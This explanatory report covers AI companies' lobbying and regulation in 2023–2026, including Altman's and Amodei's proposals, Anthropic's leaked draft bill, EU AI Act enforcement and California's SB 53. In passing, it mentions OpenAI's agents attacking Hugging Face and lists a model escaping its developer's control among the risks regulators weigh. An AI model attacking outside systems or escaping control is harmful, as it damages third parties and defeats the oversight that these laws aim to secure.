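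The money probably had little effect on the November elections. Only about 5% of the networks' direct spending in the general election went to competitive races. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said that support from an AI committee would make them less likely to back a candidate. Tech Oversight counts more than $190 million in technology industry contributions to super PACs for the midterms, but it includes a wider set of companies.

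The committees also complicate OpenAI's public position. In September 2026 the company asked for mandatory safety rules, and in November Brockman joined Altman in proposing limits on superintelligence. Yet Brockman had helped fund the network that opposes heavier regulation. The donations were his own, not OpenAI's, but legislators might give more weight to the network's message because it has $125 million behind it.

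### Altman's changing position on government approval

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away. He also proposed safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself, and audits by independent experts. This was a strong proposal under the five tests because it had an enforcer and a serious penalty. A developer without a licence would have had to stop. Around the same time, OpenAI was asking European officials to lighten parts of their AI law.

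Altman took a very different position before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. When asked about a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's, he said it would be "disastrous" for the United States' chances of staying ahead. He wanted a light-touch federal framework that would let companies move quickly. The two positions are partly compatible, since Altman might support licences for a few very powerful models and oppose them for everything else. But a licence that the government can refuse is a form of prior approval, and he had proposed licences for the kind of model OpenAI was racing to build.

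In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including evaluation before release and independent assessment. This moved the company part of the way back towards Altman's position in 2023, when he recommended a licensing agency. But unless the government can act on a bad result, the request falls well short of such an agency.

Each of Altman's positions was convenient when he took it. Senators of both parties were interested in a new agency in 2023, the Trump administration was removing AI rules in 2025, and his 2026 request came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, which would be to his credit in 2026. But lawmakers can't tell how long his current position will last, and a public statement doesn't commit OpenAI to supporting any particular bill.

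### Amodei's requests and the G7 lunch

Amodei's requests became steadily more demanding during 2026. In his June essay, he wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data about AI's effects on jobs. He conceded that these were "not enough" but had seemed to be all that was possible. That month Anthropic also asked Congress to require independent safety tests, and not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026).

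On 17 June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on AI at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in France. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China. OpenAI's Altman called for an international forum to set testing standards and analyse risks impartially. Apart from OpenAI's briefing to journalists, these details come from unnamed sources.

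The leaders argued that companies should not govern such powerful technology alone. As reported, though, their proposal included no specific obligations for companies and no consequences for refusing. It also suited their commercial interests. US export controls had just forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, and an agreement on "structured access" among friendly countries could have reopened a market. Governments do need a way to share access safely, but these commercial interests help explain why the companies raised the idea then.

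In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps that could burden his company more. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would control the pace of AI development. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The other two steps depended on governments. Amodei had not yet set out the law he wanted, but Anthropic's lobbyists were soon circulating a proposed law on Capitol Hill.

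### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October 2026. A month of public debate about slowing AI down had raised expectations, and many safety advocates thought the draft fell far short of them.

Anthropic's proposed bill is aimed at large developers. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, cites the thresholds in Anthropic's June policy framework, which covers developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Hot Air, includes a claim that the draft bill defines frontier models by a training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the one in California's law. Critics fear that such a low threshold would catch smaller companies. But if the draft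 keeps the financial conditions from June, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt however much computation it used.

Under the law Anthropic proposed to US lawmakers, covered developers would have to test models for serious risks, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. They would also need a strong security programme, a company spokesperson told AFP (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Independent evaluators would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill.

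Anthropic already does much of this, either voluntarily or because California requires it. The bill would still constrain the company, because it could not drop a legal duty by revising its own policy, which is how it dropped its pledge to pause. The bill would also bind rivals that currently do less. This would be good for safety and for Anthropic, which would no longer compete against companies that save money by skipping the work.

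The draft bill's rules for evaluators are a weak point. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft sets no standards or licensing for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would therefore compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Even with the fee rule, an evaluator that wants to be hired again would have a reason to be lenient.

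### When the government could block a model

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to block a model. It would need to show that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

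Suppose government testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks, and they expect attacks to cause $400 million in damage and thirty deaths. The department would have no case, because both figures are below the thresholds. Even if the expected harm were greater, the department would have to prove that the risk was imminent, which is difficult before release, when nobody has tried to use the model for an attack. Because the test concerns future harm, a minor incident could still reveal a risk large enough for the department to go to court, though Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale.

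Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that the draft's thresholds resemble those in California's SB 53. But California uses them to define which catastrophic risks developers must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may step in. A threshold that is reasonable for deciding what a safety plan must cover can be much too high for deciding when to stop a release.

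The draft would also bar every other federal agency or official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Under existing powers, export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Depending on how courts read the draft, it might have prevented that 19-day halt.

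Anthropic has a reasonable case for involving a judge. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and a company in a political dispute with the government has grounds to fear that officials might misuse a broad power to shut down its products. An independent court protects against that. But legislators could provide the same protection by allowing a quick appeal after an order. The government could then stop a release first and defend its decision afterwards. Bullock himself called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, although he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

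Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. In June, the company had said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". It could argue that its bill was such a law, but its critics disagreed. By 20 October, Anthropic had told legislators that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

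### The draft and the November essay

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed much stronger powers in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The table is based on Hot Air's outline of his five principles and, for state laws, on a passage quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

| Question | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November essay |
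|---|---|---|
| When can the government block a model? | When it poses an imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold | When the risk is unacceptable, or the model is too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger |
| Who decides? | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A qualified agency, through a defined procedure |
| Who tests models? | Evaluators that register with the department | Government agencies or organisations they license |
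| What happens to state laws? | Federal law overrides them on three subjects | States may go further in most areas |

The essay addresses most of the criticisms of the draft. Amodei also opposed any weakening of liability, so a company that complied with the new law could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. This position is against Anthropic's financial interest. However, while a legislator can introduce a draft bill almost unchanged, someone would still have to turn the essay into legal text. The best evidence of what Anthropic wants will be the wording its lobbyists support when Congress negotiates the details.

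Anthropic has also bound itself to less than Amodei wants the law to require. He proposed requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors, while Anthropic voluntarily adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. Amodei could fairly reply that a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, and he said Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The blogger thezvi argues separately, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a company could satisfy a legal duty to write risk reports without revealing much.

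### Regulatory capture and the need for expertise

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its own regulation that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how this might happen in US policy on general-purpose AI. It draws on a review of social science research on capture and on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about which companies were influencing policy, how they did it and what a captured outcome would look like.

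The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favor some goals too much at the expense of others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they identified agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and academic capture, in which company money or access affects research, came up in ten. Companies' control of information came up in nine. Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry and influence over the media came up in seven each.

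These counts show which methods 17 experts considered important, not how often each method works. Such a small group cannot represent everyone involved in AI policy, and the interviews took place before the spending and incidents of 2026. Still, the results suggest that the disclosed totals miss much of the influence that experts worry about. A chief executive who persuades a president to think about AI mainly as a race with China may change policy more than a dozen registered lobbyists do, yet not appear in any filing.

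Companies and many officials reply that governments cannot write good rules without industry's help. Developers know what their newest models can do, how long a proper test takes and which safeguards fail in practice. A rule written without that knowledge might require a test that doesn't work, or cover the wrong models. Wei and colleagues accept that industry participation is important to policymaking. They propose giving governments and independent organisations more expertise and funding of their own, so that officials can check what companies tell them.

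AI companies' expertise justifies their supplying test results, incident records and comments on draft rules, but it gives them much less claim to decide how much risk the public should accept or who should have the power to stop a release. Anthropic's engineers may know better than Congress how likely a model is to help with a cyber-attack, but they have no special authority on whether the threshold for government action should be five casualties or fifty.

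### Nvidia's H200 chips

Nvidia got a much more concrete result from its dealings with the government. Its H200 chips are powerful enough to train advanced AI models, and US export controls prevented the company from selling them to China. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months to lift the restriction. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's spending on registered lobbying also rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, Infobae reports.

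The order of events is consistent with Huang having persuaded Trump, but does not prove it. The government had its own reasons: Trump announced that it would receive 25% of the revenue, he wanted better trade relations with China, and some of his advisers believed that selling US chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on them. The decision went against what other AI companies wanted, including Anthropic, which had pressed for tighter export controls.

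Nvidia also gained less than it first appeared. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. In November, House leaders of both parties supported adding new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

The case shows that a legally effective decision can follow a chief executive's access within months. This was possible because existing law already let the administration decide which chips companies could export, so Huang needed to persuade only a few people rather than a majority in Congress.

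## How did the European Union come to have rules it can enforce?

The European Union (EU) can enforce rules on frontier developers because it was already writing an AI law when company leaders came to discuss the risks in 2023. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had published its draft AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman and his rivals could lobby over the law's requirements, but they were too late to offer promises instead of a bill.

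The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, must both approve an EU law of this kind. Once adopted, it applies directly in all 27 member states.

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants or marking exams, and left most others alone. A model like GPT-4 was hard to classify because it can do both of those tasks and thousands of harmless ones. AI companies therefore lobbied mostly over whether the developer of such a model should have duties, or only the business that uses it for something risky.

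### Altman's remark about leaving Europe

On 24 May 2023, the day he met Sunak in Downing Street, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He had been meeting EU regulators on a tour of European capitals. According to TIME, his main objection was that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. He called the law "not inherently flawed" and said there were technical limits to what OpenAI could do, so his warning was milder than the headlines suggested. It still put pressure on politicians who did not want Europeans to lose ChatGPT.

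Courthouse News reported that Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, accused OpenAI of blackmail. Two days after the remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) also quotes him as saying the draft would be "overregulating" but that he had heard it would be pulled back.

The Commission also sought voluntary promises. In September 2024 more than a hundred companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an "AI Pact" to start preparing for the Act before its duties applied. Unlike the White House commitments, the pact accompanied a law that was already in place and set dates for its duties to begin.

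### OpenAI's private requests

OpenAI had been making Altman's argument in private since 2022. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published a seven-page paper that the company had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. TIME obtained it through freedom of information requests. The table compares the main requests in the paper with the law.

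| OpenAI's request | Does the Act adopted in 2024 do this? |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default | Yes, but developers of general-purpose models have separate duties |
| Drop an amendment making a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work, and rely on labels instead | Yes |
| Exempt modest uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check | Largely; a system that only does a narrow or preparatory task can avoid the high-risk label |
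| Let developers update systems quickly for safety reasons without a lengthy new assessment | Only partly; a substantial change to a high-risk system needs a new assessment unless the original one covered it |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for" on the amendment. Google and Microsoft had argued for much the same thing, so the match doesn't prove that OpenAI's paper caused the changes. In the version it adopted on 14 June 2023, Parliament also added duties for powerful general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. OpenAI told TIME that it supported this new category.

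In the paper, OpenAI also used its voluntary practices to argue for lighter rules, describing its safeguards at length and suggesting that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk class. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that AI companies boast about such measures but refuse when legislators propose making them a legal minimum.

### The attempt to replace the rules with a code

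In the autumn of 2023, Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed two levels of duty: light ones for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy opposed the proposal. At a meeting on 9 November, the opposition was so strong that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

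Nine days later the three governments circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Rinke's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. Developers would publish model cards, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that authorities could impose penalties only after repeated breaches of the code. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

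The best-known argument for the three governments' position came from Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French start-up Mistral. He compared a foundation model to a programming language, noting that governments ban malware but not the language it is written in (quoted in Willison, 2023). The comparison has some merit, because the same model can help a hospital or a criminal. But unlike a programming language, a model may already be able to find security flaws. A small business that builds a product on the model cannot inspect its training data or remove a dangerous ability, while the developer may be able to.

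Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, called it short-sighted to put all the burden on the businesses that build applications. It judged that most of the possible disclosures it reviewed would cost developers little, since they already had the information. This informal estimate left out lawyers' fees, and the centre could not estimate the cost of the stricter duties for the most powerful models. An association of small European technology companies also wanted duties for model developers.

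French and German ministers listened more closely to their own start-ups. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, gives a detailed but hostile account. Mistral, the French start-up, had 22 employees and was a few months old. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022, when he was still calling for more European regulation. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It argued in its lobbying papers for regulating applications and not models, which became the German government's position.

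One French founder, Stanislas Polu of Dust, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and seen the state act on it the next. Company leaders rarely describe their influence so openly. But both governments also had their own reason to protect national companies that might compete with American ones. That reason looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was to invest €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules.

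Parliament and the Council settled the dispute in three days of talks in December 2023. They adopted the two levels, which the law firm Hogan Lovells credits with ending the deadlock. Parliament gave up much of what it had wanted for ordinary models, including checks on fundamental rights, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) called the remaining minimum "toothless". Mensch said the final Act was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral. But the three governments lost on the main point, because the law included the duties, backed them with fines, and kept the governments' codes only as a way of showing compliance.

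### What developers of general-purpose models must do

Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force that August. The rules for general-purpose models applied a year later, from 2 August 2025, following the timetable in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They cover American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU as well as European ones. A developer of any such model must:

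- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need to do so;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation and information duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's executive order. The training compute for Llama 3.1 405B was well below the American threshold but nearly four times the European one.

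Developers can still train capable models below the European threshold, for example by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. The Commission can designate such a model as posing a systemic risk anyway, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. This makes the threshold harder to evade than a fixed one, although the Commission has to notice the model and justify the designation. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it does not pose a systemic risk.

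A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attackers. The Commission expects developers to address risks that include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

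Many of these duties resemble the White House commitments on red-teaming and model weights, but a company cannot drop the duties by changing its policy. The Act does not create the licensing system that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, and developers need no official approval before a release. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### How a voluntary code serves as proof

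The Act describes the duties broadly. For instance, it requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity but doesn't specify how a company should store its models' weights. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to write a more detailed code of practice. The experts missed their deadline of 2 May 2025, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted, and the Commission published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

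Companies had lobbied hard over the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists the same companies as signatories but refers to xAI as X, the social network xAI had bought.

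Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. A company that has not signed must find another way to satisfy the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Meta, which has not signed, must assess the systemic risks of a model above the threshold just as Google does, but it has to persuade officials that its own method is good enough. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

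Several companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks but failed to do so. The code also asks its signatories to write a framework, but it expects them to follow it and to send the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they release the model. A signatory that ignored its own framework would lose its easiest proof of compliance and give officials a reason to investigate. If it withdrew from the code, it would still have a legal duty to assess and reduce risks.

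### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, a developer that ignored these duties was breaking the law, but the Commission could not fine it. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require access to the model for these evaluations, which Britain's AISI has no legal right to do. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

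Finally, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million,

which is forty times the €15 million alternative, so the maximum is €600 million. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million figure applies and can be severe: for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it is 30% of a year's revenue. These are maximums, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

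Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a software company, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks having to stop using a system until someone can prove compliance could be more disruptive than a single payment.

People outside the Commission can help it find violations. A developer's employees and contractors can report it anonymously, and businesses that build on a model can file a complaint about its developer. But the public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so an ordinary user who suspects that a company skipped its safety tests cannot use it to complain.

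### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

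The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Some may have been relying on the 2027 deadline for older models. But publishing a summary is one of the easiest duties to fulfil and check, and the number of summaries still missing a year after the duty began suggests that some developers did not take it seriously until the Commission could impose a penalty.

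By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any fines against developers under the rules for general-purpose models. This is not surprising after four months, because an information request comes before formal proceedings. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, described supervision before August as very cooperative.

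Some campaigners fear that it will stay that way. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve", Soares reported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told her that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most developers of the most capable models are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could provoke the same response.

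### Do the rules delay models and weaken European companies?

Critics of the EU's approach argue that companies will release models late in Europe, or not at all, and that European businesses will fall behind. A commentary in Fortune (2025) cited delayed launches as signs of a growing innovation gap, including that of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which was still unavailable in the EU and Britain after its launch elsewhere.

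The best evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It examined 375 releases of language models by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. It found 68 cases in which a release reached the EU or Britain later than the United States or not at all (11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain), and tentatively attributed 56 of them (82%) mainly to regulation. The total seems to count the EU and Britain separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68.

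These figures support part of the objection, because European regulation probably did delay many models. But the main cause was data-protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. Company policy also mattered, since Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, far above the average. CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point, although the companies say they are being prudent.

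Most of the delays also seem to have done limited harm. The EU's longest wait for the web version of a model ranked highest at the time was 71 days, for Claude 3 Opus in 2024, and European developers could build applications with that model from the first day. The researchers found no delays among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that US national security measures, such as the export controls on Anthropic's models, may now be a greater obstacle.

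The study cannot settle what the AI Act will do from now on. It has not been formally peer reviewed, and its data include only ten months when the duties on general-purpose models applied and none when the Commission could enforce them. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, notes the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers. A developer facing a possible fine of €600 million might well wait a few weeks to finish its risk assessment, which would be a benefit of the law if the model posed serious dangers.

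The effect on competitiveness is harder to measure. In July 2025, Sifted reported that a group of European companies had asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, warning that complex regulation threatened Europe's AI ambitions. Companies that use AI can reasonably complain if they must comply before officials have explained how. But the strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on the few developers that can afford to train very large ones. Even Mensch later called the EU's regulation "workable" and said it wasn't Europe's biggest problem, according to MLex's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*.

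The companies got part of the pause. The Commission kept the August 2025 start date for general-purpose models, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules in a package of amendments called the Omnibus. OpenAI (2026) welcomed the looser timelines and asked for continued simplification. Parliament and the Council adopted the package in 2026, days before the main high-risk duties were to begin.

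| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

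Experts quoted in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* call the recent changes a "partial retreat" before the Act was fully in operation. The postponement shows that companies can weaken a binding rule after it has passed, especially before it takes effect. But they had to persuade the Commission, Parliament and a majority of national governments to change the law for everyone.

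## How did US states turn company promises into law?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks openly, mainly by publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028. Companies had already promised much of what these laws require. By early December 2026, no state had announced a penalty under them.

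### The bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*) and used the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the bill would also have required annual outside audits. Developers would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyber-attack causing at least $500 million in damage.

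OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had promised in Seoul that May to publish safety frameworks, but only Anthropic came close to supporting a bill to require them. In July it asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

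Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. He argued that the federal government should handle the security risks of frontier models, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also wrote to object. Meta was particularly worried about models with published weights, because a developer might be held responsible for what others did after altering its model. Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, supported it. Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", Mission Local reports.

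Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

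Newsom's objection about computing power is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which also selects models by computing power. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom gave other reasons, but the second bill removed most of what the industry had disliked.

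### How a company policy became SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and Wiener drew on their report for his new bill, SB 53. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety testing and protocols that developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised. The table compares some of those promises with the text of the law.

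| Practice | As a promise | As a duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each level | The framework must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which may have several tiers |
| Protecting model weights | White House signatories promised to protect unreleased weights | The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights |
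| Using outside experts | White House signatories promised to draw on independent experts | The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outsiders, but no audit is compulsory |
| Reporting on new models | White House signatories promised public reports, with no deadline | The developer must publish a report by the time it deploys the model |
| Changing the policy | A company could rewrite its policy whenever it liked | The developer must publish a material change, with its reasons, within 30 days |

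The law clearly codifies the companies' promise on weights, keeping even the limit to unreleased weights. The biggest change is that a developer must now follow its own framework. The official summary of the bill, reproduced by CalMatters, says a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to comply with it.

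The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law has two tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers need a framework. Other frontier developers, such as a start-up that trains a huge model, must still publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but they face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

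SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can comply by following its own weak thresholds. The developer can also weaken them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 but did not prevent the change. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework for California two months earlier, so the promises in its better-known policy do not automatically become enforceable.

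SB 53's deadline for reports on new models might have led Google to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner. Under the law, a large developer could not wait 22 days after a public release, as Google did. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation, but that exemption would be hard to claim for a model that anyone could use for free.

### What companies obtained before the vote

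Anthropic gave Wiener's side technical help with SB 53, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade association that represents large technology companies, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A California State Assembly analysis lists the late amendments. Legislators:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
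- exempted false or misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- let companies keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view and give the state confidential summaries instead;
- stopped cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

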